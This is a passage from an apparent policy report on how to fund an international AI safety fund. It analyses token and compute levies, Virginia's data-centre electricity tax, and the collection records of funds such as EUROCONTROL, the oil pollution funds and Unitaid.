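3. If it cannot confirm the number, it charges a standard rate that reflects the average use of that type of model in that language.
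4. If the standard rate fails too, the company has to show independent auditors how the model generated its answers, so that they can count the tokens themselves.
5. Once one of these methods has worked, the cloud provider confirms the tax and reports it to the government.

The outside audit is difficult because the same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. A model might process "unbelievable" as one token or as three: "un", "believ" and "able". An AI company could charge customers for the higher number and report the lower one. It could also secretly use a cheaper model than the one it names. Many models also produce long chains of reasoning tokens that neither the customer nor the auditor sees.

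Tax inspectors could avoid some of this by checking payments instead of tokens. If the tax is a percentage of the price, they can compare the company's tax return with customers' invoices, as they do for value added tax. They need an exact token count only if the tax is a fixed sum per token, or if customers pay a flat monthly fee or nothing.

Irwin and colleagues model the standard rate on Norway's oil tax, which uses official prices when the government cannot trust the prices companies report. Suppose a type of model averages 1,000 tokens per answer, and the standard rate is set at that average. A company that reports 400 and cannot prove it would pay for 1,000. But a company that uses 1,500 would also pay for 1,000 if its records could not be verified, so it would gain by making them impossible to verify. The standard rate therefore has to be well above the average, so that failing the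 audit costs more than passing it.

Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has yet worked out how to do the outside audit or set the standard rates. For now, only the full audit would work, and they expect it to be harder to write into law because AI companies would have to reveal trade secrets. They still rate a token tax as highly auditable, but that rating fits their plan better than anything a tax authority could use today. The check is also weaker when a cloud company develops its own models, as Google does, because they would place the same duties on the combined company, which would then be auditing itself.

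Self-hosted models are the largest gap. A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own chips buys no tokens, and no cloud provider sees its use. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international chip registry and monitoring built into the hardware, but this would again require meters that don't exist. Faivre and Cen add that a tax on tokens alone would encourage companies to develop AI in-house and would miss most of the training that produces new models. They suggest combining it with a charge on data centres.

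Irwin and colleagues concede that operations may be easier to audit than tokens, but they think tokens are the more stable base. If a company improved its model so that it wrote the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, they argue, a charge on operations would fall by half while the token tax would stay the same. That is true if the tax is a fixed sum per token. But their own example uses a percentage tax, whose revenue also depends on the price, so it could fall by half too if competition forced the company to pass on its savings. They are open to combining the two charges.

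They also expect high administrative costs, because someone would have to run the audits and keep updating the standard rates, but they argue that these costs would be small compared with the tax revenue that governments stand to lose to automation. The costs would matter more to a fund that needs only $1 billion. If the audits cost $100 million a year, they would take a tenth of its income.

### Virginia's tax on data-centre electricity

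Virginia uses an existing record, the electricity bill, to tax data centres. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators owe 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour consumed between 1 July 2026 and 30 June 2028. The electricity supplier lists the tax as a separate item on the bill. If several companies share a data centre, the one responsible for the electricity account is liable. The state's utility regulator collects the tax monthly under existing state rules on audits, interest and penalties.

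Some data centres generate their own power, so no supplier can bill them for it. Their operators must pay the regulator directly each month and report their consumption each quarter to the environmental agency, which verifies it with the regulator. National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026) finds it surprising that the law does not exempt wind and solar power from this rule. An exemption might have helped the climate, but it would have given operators a way to avoid the tax.

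The law covers facilities that mainly store, manage and process data, and excludes those whose main function is internet access or communication services. It does not define AI, so a data centre that keeps bank records pays the same rate as one that trains frontier models. This makes the tax easier to collect, but if it were used to fund AI safety, many companies that contribute little to AI risk would have to pay it.

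Virginia keeps no more than $600 million a year from the tax and refunds the rest, minus administrative costs, to operators in proportion to what they paid. In the National Law Review's example, the tax brings in $650 million, and a data centre that paid 1 percent of it gets back $500,000. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, revenue reaches the limit at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. Above that level, the tax works like a contribution key, because the total the state keeps stays the same and each operator's share depends on how much electricity it used.

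The first payments were late even though the meters and bills were already in place. The September collection covered July and August, when a steady $600 million a year would have produced $100 million. It brought in $25 million because older payment systems at some utilities delayed the rest, according to *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (Kutner, 2026). The state received $66.5 million in October, which raised the total to $91.4 million, according to *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October* (Schmidt, 2026). Virginia still expects $600 million by the end of June, for which it needs almost $64 million a month from November. October's figure was slightly higher, but it may include late payments for the summer.

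The tax was a compromise. Virginia exempts data-centre equipment from sales tax, and its Senate had voted to end that exemption, worth a projected $1.6 billion a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Officials Debate Whether It's Time to Scrap Tax Breaks* (2026). An industry group warned that a sales tax of at least 5.3 percent would "effectively halt investment". Lawmakers kept the exemption and taxed electricity instead. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, cautions against comparing the exemption's value too directly with other sums, because companies report the value themselves and it changes with the pace of construction. Still, the new tax will clearly cost operators much less than the Senate's plan would have.

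Data-centre operators had long protected their tax breaks by threatening to build elsewhere. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* explains that this threat had weakened by 2026 because other states were considering restrictions or bans on new data centres. Virginia is also the world's largest data-centre hub, and a state with fewer sites might have had to settle for less.

### What rate would raise $1 billion

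Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for that year. A 0.14 percent levy on that spending would raise about $1 billion. The spending includes buildings and other things besides chips, so a levy on AI hardware alone would need a higher rate to raise the same amount. If hardware made up 60 percent of the total, the rate would be 0.23 percent.

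Revenue figures for AI companies are less certain. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither figure is audited. Together they come to about $135 billion, so a levy of 0.74 percent would raise $1 billion. But annualised figures scale up a recent month or quarter to a full year, and a fast-growing company has earned much less than that over the past 12 months. A company whose annualised revenue rose steadily from $20 billion to $70 billion over a year would have earned about $45 billion in that year.

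A 3 percent charge on the tax-exempt equipment and software that data-centre operators bought in Virginia alone in fiscal 2025 would have financed the whole fund. Those purchases totalled $33.2 billion, according to Mondaq's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*.

| Levy base | Size | Rate that raises $1 billion | Rate needed if the base halves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
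| Capital spending of four companies, 2026 plans | $725 billion | 0.14% | 0.28% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, unaudited | $135 billion | 0.74% | 1.48% |
| Exempt data-centre purchases in Virginia, fiscal 2025 | $33.2 billion | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Data-centre electricity in Virginia, implied by the $600 million forecast | 54.5 billion kWh | 1.8 cents per kWh | 3.7 cents per kWh |

If a base halves and the rate stays the same, the fund collects $500 million. A large drop in capital spending would only undo recent growth. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, and the 2026 rate would have raised $566 million from that.

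When chip sales drop, a levy on all chips in use would lose less revenue than a levy on new chips. Suppose the world has 5 million advanced chips and companies normally add 2 million a year. To raise $1 billion, the fund could charge $500 for each new chip or about $143 for each of the 7 million chips in use at the end of the year. If companies bought only 1 million chips, the levy on new chips would raise $500 million, and the levy on all chips in use would raise about $857 million. Over several years of weak sales, revenue from the levy on all chips would fall too, as owners retired old ones.

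The fund could also reset its rate every year by dividing its budget by the previous year's base. If spending halved and then stayed low, the fund would be short for one year and collect the full $1 billion in the next. But the rate would double just after a slump, and companies would probably lobby for a delay.

### Innovation, double charging and a shrinking base

Opponents of AI taxes warn that they slow innovation and drive companies abroad. Irwin and colleagues accept that high taxes influence where innovative companies settle, so they would exempt smaller companies and introduce the tax gradually, once AI profits reach transformative levels. That delay makes sense for a tax meant to replace lost income tax, but it would deprive a safety fund of revenue in the early years, when, in Gan's model, research does the most good.

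A low levy would give companies little reason to move their data centres. A company that builds a $10 billion data centre would owe about $14 million under the 0.14 percent levy, which is about what it costs to borrow $10 billion for ten days at 5 percent interest. Avoiding the levy by moving the project would hardly be worth even a short delay. The sales tax that Virginia's industry said would halt investment was about 38 times higher. Some risk remains even at a low rate. Faivre and Cen point out that small tax changes can cause large moves when companies face an all-or-nothing choice, such as where to put their next site. They recommend that neighbouring jurisdictions adopt such taxes together. If a major AI power stayed out, a levy would have to stay low to keep its tax base.

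Customers may bear much of the cost. If AI companies passed on a 0.74 percent levy in full, a $20 subscription would rise by 15 cents. Irwin and colleagues worry that higher prices could exclude people who can barely afford AI services, and they call for economic modelling of this effect. The concern is serious at the 10 percent rate in their example, but much less so at the rate this fund would need.

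Double charging is more likely to cause trouble, because a single chatbot answer depends on chips, electricity and tokens. If three countries each put a levy on a different one of these to raise the full $1 billion, companies would pay $3 billion. Even a single government can charge twice, as Virginia does by adding its new tax to its existing tax on electricity use. Irwin and colleagues' exemption for sales between businesses would prevent some double charging but shrink the base. If only 30 percent of the $135 billion came from final customers, the rate would have to rise from 0.74 to 2.5 percent. Governments could instead let companies deduct levies that their suppliers had already paid. A cloud provider that owed $10 million on its electricity could subtract the $4 million that a chipmaker had paid on the provider's chips.

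A levy can also reduce the activity it taxes. Suppose every 1 percent rise in price cuts AI use by 2 percent, which would be a strong reaction. A 0.74 percent levy would then reduce use by about 1.5 percent, and the fund would collect $985 million instead of $1 billion. Under the same assumption, a 20 percent levy would reduce use by 40 percent. At the low rates this fund needs, companies that relocate or relabel their products threaten its income more than customers who use less AI.

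The opposite problem is that the fund would earn more when AI companies grow. Virginia used revenue from its electricity tax to lower health insurance rates for 200,000 people. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that this could give the state a stake in seeing more data centres built. A safety fund would have a similar stake in the growth of the companies it tests, and its managers might hesitate to recommend a pause that would cut their budget.

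A limit like Virginia's would weaken that incentive. Suppose the levy rate were 0.21 percent of capital spending, enough to raise $1.5 billion, and the fund refunded everything above $1 billion. The fund would then gain nothing from further growth in spending, and spending could fall by a third before the fund lost income. If spending fell by half, the fund would still collect $750 million.

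## How levies reach existing international funds

Unlike Virginia's electricity tax, which goes to the state, a levy for an international fund has to get from companies to an organisation with no tax inspectors, often through a government that has other uses for the money. Existing funds have tried at least five routes, and the two with the best collection records bill companies directly.

### A ticket tax that governments can choose to pass on

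Unitaid, a partnership hosted by the World Health Organization, helps poorer countries get tests and treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Much of its money comes from a small tax on airline tickets. As Unitaid describes the process, passengers on outbound flights pay the tax with their fare, at a rate that depends on the destination and class of travel. The airline collects the tax and regularly reports the amount to the national authorities. The government can then give some or all of the proceeds to Unitaid.

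Airlines must pay the levy, but no treaty obliges the government to pass the money on to Unitaid, so Unitaid's *2024 Financial Statements with Audit Opinion* (2025) list its operating revenue as voluntary contributions. The United Nations says the levy has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006. That is about $130 million a year, or 13 percent of what the hypothetical AI fund needs.

Ten countries have contributed through the tax at some point: France, South Korea, Chile and seven African countries. France is by far the largest contributor. An amendment to the aid budget in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, proposed cancelling the country's contribution of €85 million a year. Its sponsors complained that France was providing 56 percent of Unitaid's funding, which they considered disproportionate and a source of excessive dependence. If their figure is right,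 Unitaid's total income is about €150 million a year, and one parliament could remove more than half of it.

France was already cutting other aid. Its 2026 budget was to reduce development aid by €800 million, to 18 percent below the 2025 level, according to allAfrica's *France Cuts Funding for Global Fund to Fight Aids, TB and Malaria*. Passengers were still paying the ticket tax, but their payments gave Unitaid no claim on the money.

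In mid-2025, eight governments, including France, Spain, Kenya and Barbados, formed a coalition to spread such taxes on passengers who fly in business or first class or by private jet. These passengers can easily afford a higher tax. But each government still sets its own rate and decides how to use the proceeds, so a larger coalition would not necessarily mean more money for Unitaid.

### Oil companies billed under a treaty

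The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay people who suffer losses from a tanker spill when the shipowner and its insurer do not cover the full damage. The main one, the 1992 Fund, has 123 member states. Governments run it, but oil companies finance it because the treaty makes the companies themselves liable for contributions.

A company has to contribute if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a calendar year. That state's government reports the company's name and tonnage to the fund. The member states then decide how much the fund needs, and the fund invoices the company. In November 2025 the member states set contributions of £34.5 million, payable by 1 March 2026. According to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), £8 million of this was for the general fund and the rest was for damage from three spills.

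The members reported about 1.43 billion tonnes of oil for 2024, so the general contribution is a little over half a penny per tonne. A refinery that received 10 million tonnes would owe about £56,000. If imports fall, the rate per tonne rises so that the fund still bills the sum it needs.

Companies have paid 98 percent of what the fund has invoiced. Member states' reporting is less reliable, which matters because the fund can't send a normal invoice to a company it doesn't know about. At the end of 2025, 30 member states had reports outstanding. The Dominican Republic had not filed one for any year since 1999, and Syria had missed 16 years.

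The fund can respond by estimating a country's oil imports from other data and invoicing the companies on that basis. It can do this for past years too, according to Comité Maritime International's *Highlights from the November 2024 sessions of the governing bodies*. The members adopted this rule only in 2023, and two years later the fund's director was still concentrating on six countries with long gaps.

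The fund can also delay compensation to governments. If a state is two or more years behind with its reports, or has a company whose contributions are that far overdue, the fund still assesses the government's claims after a spill but does not pay them until the problem is solved. Fifteen states were in this position in February 2026, according to the IOPC Funds' *Report on the Applicability of 1992 Fund Resolution No12* (2026). Fishermen and hotel owners in those countries can still receive money, since the rule covers only claims from public authorities. Another 21 states did not face this delay but, like the 15, could not sit on the fund's executive committee or nominate members of its audit body.

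Delayed compensation matters little to a government that doesn't expect a spill. It may matter more to Russia, which is on the list because of overdue contributions and has two 2024 spills among the fund's open cases.

When a company doesn't pay, it owes the debt itself, and its government is not automatically liable. The fund charges interest, and the treaty requires the fund's director to take action against the company, in court if necessary, unless the company is plainly insolvent or the members decide that a case isn't worthwhile. The government must make sure its national law allows the fund to collect. A government can also choose to take over the obligation to pay its companies' contributions.

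Some companies cannot pay even if they want to. According to Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund*, international sanctions have stopped payments from Iran, and the fund has waived interest on the missed payments since 2023 and still covers spills there.

The treaty also applies only in its member states. The United States attends meetings only as an observer, and in China the treaty applies only to Hong Kong. The fund can manage without contributions from the United States and mainland China because it does not have to pay for spill damage there. An AI safety fund, however, would need to test American and Chinese models even if neither country joined.

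### Airlines billed for the airspace they use

EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation for air traffic management, bills airlines on behalf of 41 European states for guiding aircraft through their airspace. Its authority comes from an agreement that its members signed in 1981. For each country a flight crosses, the charge is:

*charge = (kilometres flown ÷ 100) × √(maximum take-off weight in tonnes ÷ 50) × national rate*

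For example, a 72-tonne aircraft has a weight factor of 1.2. If it flies 500 kilometres over France and 300 over Germany, the airline gets one bill for both parts of the flight. At the 2025 rates of €79.96 for France and €99.91 for Germany, it owes about €480 for the French part and €360 for the German part.

EUROCONTROL calculates the charges from the records of national authorities and its own traffic management centre, which already track each aircraft for safety, so it does not depend on airlines to declare their flights. It sends bills every month and passes the money on every week. If it doesn't know who operated an aircraft, it can bill the owner. Airlines have 60 days to dispute a charge, but successful disputes affected only 0.08 percent of flights in 2025, according to EUROCONTROL's *Report on the Operation of the Route Charges System in 2025*.

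That year it billed €11.8 billion and recovered 99.7 percent. Running the system cost €22 million, or 0.19 percent of the amount billed. The charges also reach foreign companies, since aircraft registered outside the participating countries accounted for almost a quarter of the total.

An airline has 30 days to pay, and in 2025 it owed interest at 13.79 percent a year after that. A €1 million bill paid a month late would therefore have incurred about €11,000 in interest. EUROCONTROL can go to court in a member state, and the other members enforce the judgment. Its most effective threat is probably that it can ask a member state to detain the airline's aircraft or refuse it air navigation services. Losing the use of a passenger jet for a day can cost an airline more than it owes for many flights.

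These remedies can't protect the system's income when flights stop. Charges fell from about €8 billion a year before the pandemic to €3.2 billion in 2020, FlightGlobal reported. A similar drop of 60 percent would leave the hypothetical AI fund with $400 million, too little even for testing, monitoring and scientific assessment. Air traffic controllers still had to work when the skies were nearly empty, so European governments decided to recover the shortfall through later charges. A4E, the airlines' lobby group, put the shortfall at €5.4 billion and objected that no normal supplier could bill its customers for past losses. The airlines had a point, but recovering those losses is also how the service kept its long-term income. An AI fund with the same right could borrow during a slump and raise its rates afterwards.

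More recently, courts have frozen route charges that EUROCONTROL collects for states, because creditors were seeking to collect on judgments against those states over matters unrelated to aviation. *Safeguarding the Integrity of the European Route Charges System* (2026), by the controllers' organisations ATCEUC and IFATCA, reports that the latest cases affect the air navigation providers of Romania and Poland, and that earlier ones involved Bosnia and Herzegovina and Albania.

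Romania and Poland together received about €669 million through EUROCONTROL in 2025, so the sums at risk are large. The controllers have an interest in the outcome, since route charges help pay their salaries, but they sensibly propose stronger legal protection for the charges and banking arrangements that keep a case against one state from tying up money for the others.

### A share of every carbon credit

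The Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects that help developing countries cope with climate change, took its levy from carbon credits before anyone received them. Under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, projects that cut emissions in developing countries could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they cut. Rich countries and their companies bought these credits to meet their own targets. Two of every 100 credits a project earned went to the Adaptation Fund, and the World Bank sold them on its behalf.

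This route made arrears almost impossible. A project that earned a million credits received 980,000, and the fund got the other 20,000 without sending an invoice. The founders originally meant the credits to provide all of the fund's money, according to Scaling Community of Practice's *Mainstreaming Scaling*.

But the fund received credits, which it had to sell to raise cash. At its first sale, in 2009, it got an average of €12.17 each for 600,000 credits, according to Energy Risk's *Adaptation Fund sells first CERs*. Projects then produced far more credits than buyers needed, and the European Union, the largest market, restricted their use from 2013. By 2015 the market price had fallen to between 40 and 50 cents, which cut the value of the fund's share of a million credits from about €243,000 at the first sale to about €9,000.

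The World Bank sold some credits well above the market price. According to its *Trustee Presentation*, sales in the first part of 2015 brought in about $3.5 million, of which €2.6 million was a premium that buyers chose to pay. Around four-fifths of the levy's income in that period was therefore closer to donations.

By the end of 2014, the fund had received $190.8 million from credits and $277.3 million from donors, according to the World Bank. The levy, which was meant to make the fund independent of donors, had brought in only about 41 percent of its income.

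The Adaptation Fund is due to move to the carbon market of the Paris Agreement, which sets aside 5 percent of credits for adaptation. The timing is unsettled because governments haven't made clear when that share counts as available, according to SLYCAN Trust's *Matters Related to the Adaptation Fund* (2026). A larger share would not protect the fund from another crash in credit prices. If credits sold for €0.45, 5 percent of a million credits would bring in €22,500, less than a tenth of what 2 percent earned at the price of the first sale.

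### A payment that companies are only asked to make

The Cali Fund asks companies to pay for their use of genetic data from nature. A drug company can design a product from a plant's published gene sequence without visiting the country where the plant grows. In 2024, members of the UN biodiversity convention agreed that large companies that benefit from such data should contribute 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue. The fund opened in February 2025 to support conservation, with at least half of its money meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

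Under the agreement, companies "should" contribute, but the rates are indicative and the fund can't send a binding invoice. Companies that contribute get a certificate, but they can keep using the public databases without contributing. Governments may make the payment compulsory under their own laws, but the agreement does not require them to.

The first publicly announced contribution, in late 2025, was $1,000 from TierraViva AI, a start-up. A drug company with $10 billion in profits would be expected to pay $100 million under the profit formula. Its managers would have to justify the payment to shareholders when its competitors had not paid, and the certificate is a weak justification. Companies therefore face the same problem as countries A and B.

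The UN has suggested a similar arrangement for its proposed Global Fund for AI, in which technology platforms would voluntarily contribute between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of relevant transactions. The UN report cites Unitaid's ticket tax as an inspiration, but airlines must collect that tax. Platforms could decline to pay, as drug companies can with the Cali Fund.

### How the five routes compare

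| Route | Legal force | Record of payment | Stability of the base | Dependence on national legislatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket tax for Unitaid | Airlines must pay the state, but the state may keep the money | Over $2.5 billion since 2006, with heavy reliance on France | Fairly steady, except when travel collapses | High, because they can cut the contribution every year |
| Oil pollution funds | Treaty makes companies liable | 98% paid, but 30 states had reports missing | High, because the fund resets the rate to match its needs | Low once national law gives effect to the treaty |
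| EUROCONTROL | Treaty makes airlines liable | 99.7% recovered on 2025 bills | Charges fell 60% in 2020, but states could recover the loss later | Low |
| Adaptation Fund | Automatic deduction from new credits | No arrears, but only $190.8 million by the end of 2014 | Very low, because credit prices collapsed | Low for the deduction, high for the rules that create demand |
| Cali Fund | None unless national law adds it | First announced payment was $1,000 | Fairly steady sales, but few companies pay | High if the payment is to become compulsory |

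Airlines pay EUROCONTROL billions, while far smaller sums reach the Cali Fund, so the size of the charge does not explain these results. The oil funds and EUROCONTROL both have named debtors, specific bills and a right to collect them. EUROCONTROL does slightly better, perhaps because it has its own records of what each airline owes and can interrupt the business of an airline that doesn't pay. The oil funds have to wait for governments to send them the records.

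The Adaptation Fund collected everything it was owed and still ran short of money. A fund that takes a percentage of something needs either a steady price for it or the power to change the percentage. The oil funds can change their rate because their members first decide how much to raise, then divide that sum by the tonnage.

### Why a finance ministry may keep the money

Ticket taxes and most compute levies would pass through a national treasury, so their supporters usually want to earmark the proceeds. Friends of the Global Fund Europe (2025), which campaigns for health funding, argues that France's taxes on airline tickets and financial transactions have provided predictable money, safe from short-term budget pressures.

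France's experience is less reassuring. It created a special solidarity fund in 2005 to manage the ticket tax (Unitaid, 2024). By the time deputies proposed cancelling France's contribution to Unitaid, the solidarity fund was a line in the aid budget that they could amend like any other. In March 2025, France raised its tax on a short economy-class flight from €2.63 to €7.40, but the extra money went to the general budget.

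Finance ministries have reasonable grounds for disliking earmarks. An earmarked tax rarely raises the amount a programme needs. If AI companies' revenue doubled, a safety fund that received a fixed percentage would get twice as much money, whether or not it had good projects to spend it on. If revenue halved, the fund would have to dismiss testers even if their work was just as urgent. A government that earmarks many taxes also has less money it can redirect in a war or recession. For these reasons, many countries pay most taxes into a single account and let the legislature decide how to spend the money.

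A government can also formally honour an earmark while the fund gains little or nothing. Suppose a country gives the AI fund $200 million a year from its general budget, then introduces a compute levy that raises $300 million.

| What the government does | The fund receives | Change for the fund | Change for the treasury |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gives the fund the levy and keeps its old grant | $500 million | +$300 million | 0 |
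| Gives the fund the levy and ends its old grant | $300 million | +$100 million | +$200 million |
| Caps the fund's share of the levy at $200 million and ends its old grant | $200 million | 0 | +$300 million |

In all three cases, a minister could truthfully say that the levy pays for AI safety. In the last one, companies pay $300 million more but the fund gets nothing extra. To prevent this, a law would have to protect the old grant as well as the new revenue, and a later legislature could still change that law.

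A treaty gives more protection, as it does for the EU's customs duties. An AI treaty could let each government keep 10 percent of its compute levy to cover its costs and require it to send the rest to the fund within 30 days. Governments would then need to collect about $1.11 billion for the fund to receive $1 billion.

The money is safer still if companies pay the fund directly, as oil companies do, because a finance minister can't divert a payment that the treasury never receives. The treaty should also state that the money belongs to the fund from the moment a company pays. EUROCONTROL collects its charges on behalf of states, so those states' creditors can try to seize the money. Creditors would have much less to claim from an AI fund that owned its revenue and had legal immunity for its accounts.

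### What each route would look like for compute

| Compute version | Who reports | Who invoices | Who pays | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National levy passed on by choice | Data-centre operators report to the tax authority | The tax authority | Operators pay the state, which may pay the fund | The tax authority can sue operators, but the fund can sue nobody |
| Liability under a treaty | Operators report to their government, which informs the fund | The fund | Operators with more than a set number of chips | The fund, in the courts of the country where the chips are |
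| Charge on use in member countries | Cloud providers and AI companies report to a joint billing office | The billing office, every month | Companies that sell AI services to customers in those countries | The billing office, or a member state at its request |
| Share of computing time | Cloud providers report to a regulator | Nobody, because the share is set aside automatically | Cloud providers, in chip-hours | The regulator |
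| Suggested contribution | Companies that choose to take part | Nobody | The same companies | Nobody |

The national levy would be the quickest to introduce, because a government could begin alone and use its own tax office. But it would also make the fund dependent on that government. If one country provided 56 percent of the AI fund's budget, as France reportedly does for Unitaid, and then kept the money, the fund would have $440 million left. Even if the fund stopped all research, that would not quite pay for testing, monitoring and scientific assessment.

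Liability under a treaty would give the fund a firmer claim. At the earlier rate of $694 per H100-equivalent, a company with 20,000 chips in a member country would owe about $13.9 million, wherever it was headquartered. Like the oil funds, the AI fund could send an estimated invoice when a government didn't report. It would need that power from the start; the oil funds adopted it long after some states had stopped reporting.

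An AI levy would need a more carefully designed size threshold than the oil levy. A company that received slightly more than 150,000 tonnes of oil would owe less than £1,000 at the 2025 general rate, so it has little reason to stay below the limit. If an AI levy applied only to companies with at least 10,000 chips but charged them for every chip, the ten-thousandth chip would trigger a bill of $6.9 million. Companies might stop at 9,999 or divide their chips among subsidiaries. To discourage this, the fund could charge only for chips above the threshold and, as the oil treaty does, count companies under common control together.

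Membership would be the larger problem. The United States and China together have about 90 percent of the world's AI compute. If neither joined, the fund could charge for only about 144,000 of the 1.44 million H100-equivalents in the October 2025 estimate. It would have to charge $694 per chip to raise $100 million a year, and nearly $7,000 per chip to raise $1 billion. The oil funds can raise their rate when tonnage falls because half a penny per tonne is trivial, but a company facing $7,000 a year per chip would have a strong reason to build its next data centre in the United States.

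A charge on use could avoid some of this. EUROCONTROL bills an American airline for flying over France, and a group of countries could likewise bill an American AI company for serving French customers, even from a data centre in Texas. If customers in the member countries accounted for 40 percent of the combined $135 billion revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, a 1.85 percent charge on those sales would raise $1 billion. If a company refused to pay, member governments could bar it from selling to customers in their countries, roughly as an airline can be barred from airspace.

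Airlines, however, pay for a service that they use on every flight. Most of the AI fund's work would benefit the public, so a company might reasonably call the charge a tax and ask which law allowed an international office to impose it. The member states would have to pass laws authorizing the charge, or at least make payment a condition of selling advanced AI services in their markets.

Collection need not cost much. A billing office with the same running costs as EUROCONTROL's, about €22 million a year, would use 2 to 3 percent of the fund's income. It would handle far fewer transactions than EUROCONTROL, which processes 11 million flights a year. But it would have to audit companies' statements about where their customers are, whereas EUROCONTROL knows where every aircraft is.

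Sanctions could block payments under either treaty-based version. A Chinese company on an American sanctions list might owe the fund money and find no bank willing to send it. The fund would then record growing arrears for a company that had tried to pay. To avoid this, the treaty could let such companies pay into an account in their own country, which the fund would use only for research and testing there.

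A share of computing time suits an AI fund better than carbon credits suited the Adaptation Fund, because safety researchers can use it directly. If a chip-hour cost $2, a fund that needed $200 million worth of computing a year would need 100 million chip-hours, or about 0.8 percent of what 1.44 million chips provide in a year. If the price dropped to 50 cents, the fund could still do the same research with those hours. Only the hours it sold for cash would lose value, so it should not rely on selling them to pay its staff.

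The cloud providers could cheat by handing over their oldest chips, or time at hours when nobody else wanted it. The rules would have to specify the type of chip and how long a research team could use it without interruption. The fund would also need to keep its most sensitive tests off the machines of any company whose models it was testing.

A suggested contribution would not need these rules. If OpenAI and Anthropic both paid the Cali Fund's rate of 0.1 percent on their annualised revenue, the AI fund would receive $135 million. At the rates the UN suggests for technology transactions, the same revenue would yield between $13.5 million and $67.5 million. Even if both companies paid every year, a fund that needs $1 billion would have to raise most of its money elsewhere.

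## When a major AI power or company refuses to pay

A compute levy could survive if most countries refused to pay, but it would struggle without the United States. A US refusal would leave about three-quarters of the world's AI compute outside the levy, so a charge of $694 per H100-equivalent would raise about $250 million a year instead of $1 billion. Companies that owed the levy in other countries would also have a reason to build their next data centre in the United States. Most leading AI developers and chip designers are American or Chinese, so either government could also tell its companies not to cooperate.

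Irwin and colleagues consider the objection that these two powers could veto a token tax by threatening smaller countries. They answer that a coalition would be harder to stop than a single country, and note that the EU passed its data protection law and its AI Act despite American opposition. But those laws mainly regulate companies' conduct, and governments have found it harder to stay united when they wanted to collect money.

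### How a charge on shipping emissions stalled

In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) approved a draft of the Net-Zero Framework, which would have put the first global price on an industry's greenhouse gas emissions. The IMO (2025) planned to apply it to ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which emit 85 percent of international shipping's carbon dioxide. Ships would have had to use cleaner fuel over time, and those that missed their targets could have used credits from cleaner ships or bought "remedial units" by paying into a new Net-Zero Fund. The fund would have rewarded the cleanest ships and helped developing countries.

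The draft had two targets. A ship would have paid $100 for each tonne of emissions between the stricter target and the easier one, and $380 for each tonne beyond the easier one. A ship with 2,000 tonnes charged at the lower rate and 1,000 at the higher rate would have owed $580,000.

Final adoption needed two-thirds of the votes cast, and only the 108 countries that had ratified the relevant part of the treaty could vote, according to the shipping news service ENGINE. The rules would then have taken effect automatically unless a third of those countries, or countries with half the world's tonnage, objected. The IMO has used this "tacit acceptance" procedure since 1973, according to Lloyd's List. The procedure binds governments that do nothing, which is useful for a charge that many legislatures would never take the time to approve.

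The United States stayed away from the April meeting and then campaigned against the framework. Four cabinet secretaries called it a global carbon tax in the US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that the United States threatened tariffs and port charges. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that it also threatened sanctions and visa restrictions.

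At the adoption meeting in October, the United States asked for a switch to explicit acceptance, which would have required two-thirds of the countries to confirm in writing that they accepted the rules. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, warns that this would have left the starting date open and that some deadlines might have passed before the rules took effect. Members never voted on the switch. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, which needed only a simple majority rather than the two-thirds required to adopt the charge, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49.

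American ships make up a small part of the world's merchant fleet, so the framework could have raised nearly all of its money without them. The United States stopped it by changing how other governments voted. Its threats were probably not the only reason, since oil producers had their own objections and BIMCO thought support was already weak in April. But when members met again in spring 2026 without a decisive vote ahead, 15 countries had moved towards the framework and only two away from it. Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84* reports a count by University College London of 59 countries in favour and 51 that wanted to reopen it, which would still have fallen well short of two-thirds.

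By then the United States had asked the IMO to abandon the framework, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Schuler's *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (2026) reports that Liberia and Panama, which register a large part of the world's tonnage, backed the American push to examine alternatives. In December the members cancelled the session at which they had planned to adopt the charge.

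IMO members now have a weaker compromise to discuss. Carbon Brief's *UPDATED* (2026) describes an outline that starts with a single target, leaves its level open and lets shipping companies invest in clean projects instead of paying the fund. The companies could earn returns on those investments, so missing a target might make them money. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that the United States proposes a voluntary reward scheme and that talks resume in April 2027. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026), members must circulate substantive changes for six months before adopting them. Ships would not have to comply before 2030.

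An AI treaty that copied the IMO's rules would need a different test for objections. If countries with half the world's compute could block the levy, the United States could do so alone. The investment option would also be risky, because a developer could count research it had already planned, including work that mainly made its models more capable.

### Taxes that Washington persuaded others to drop

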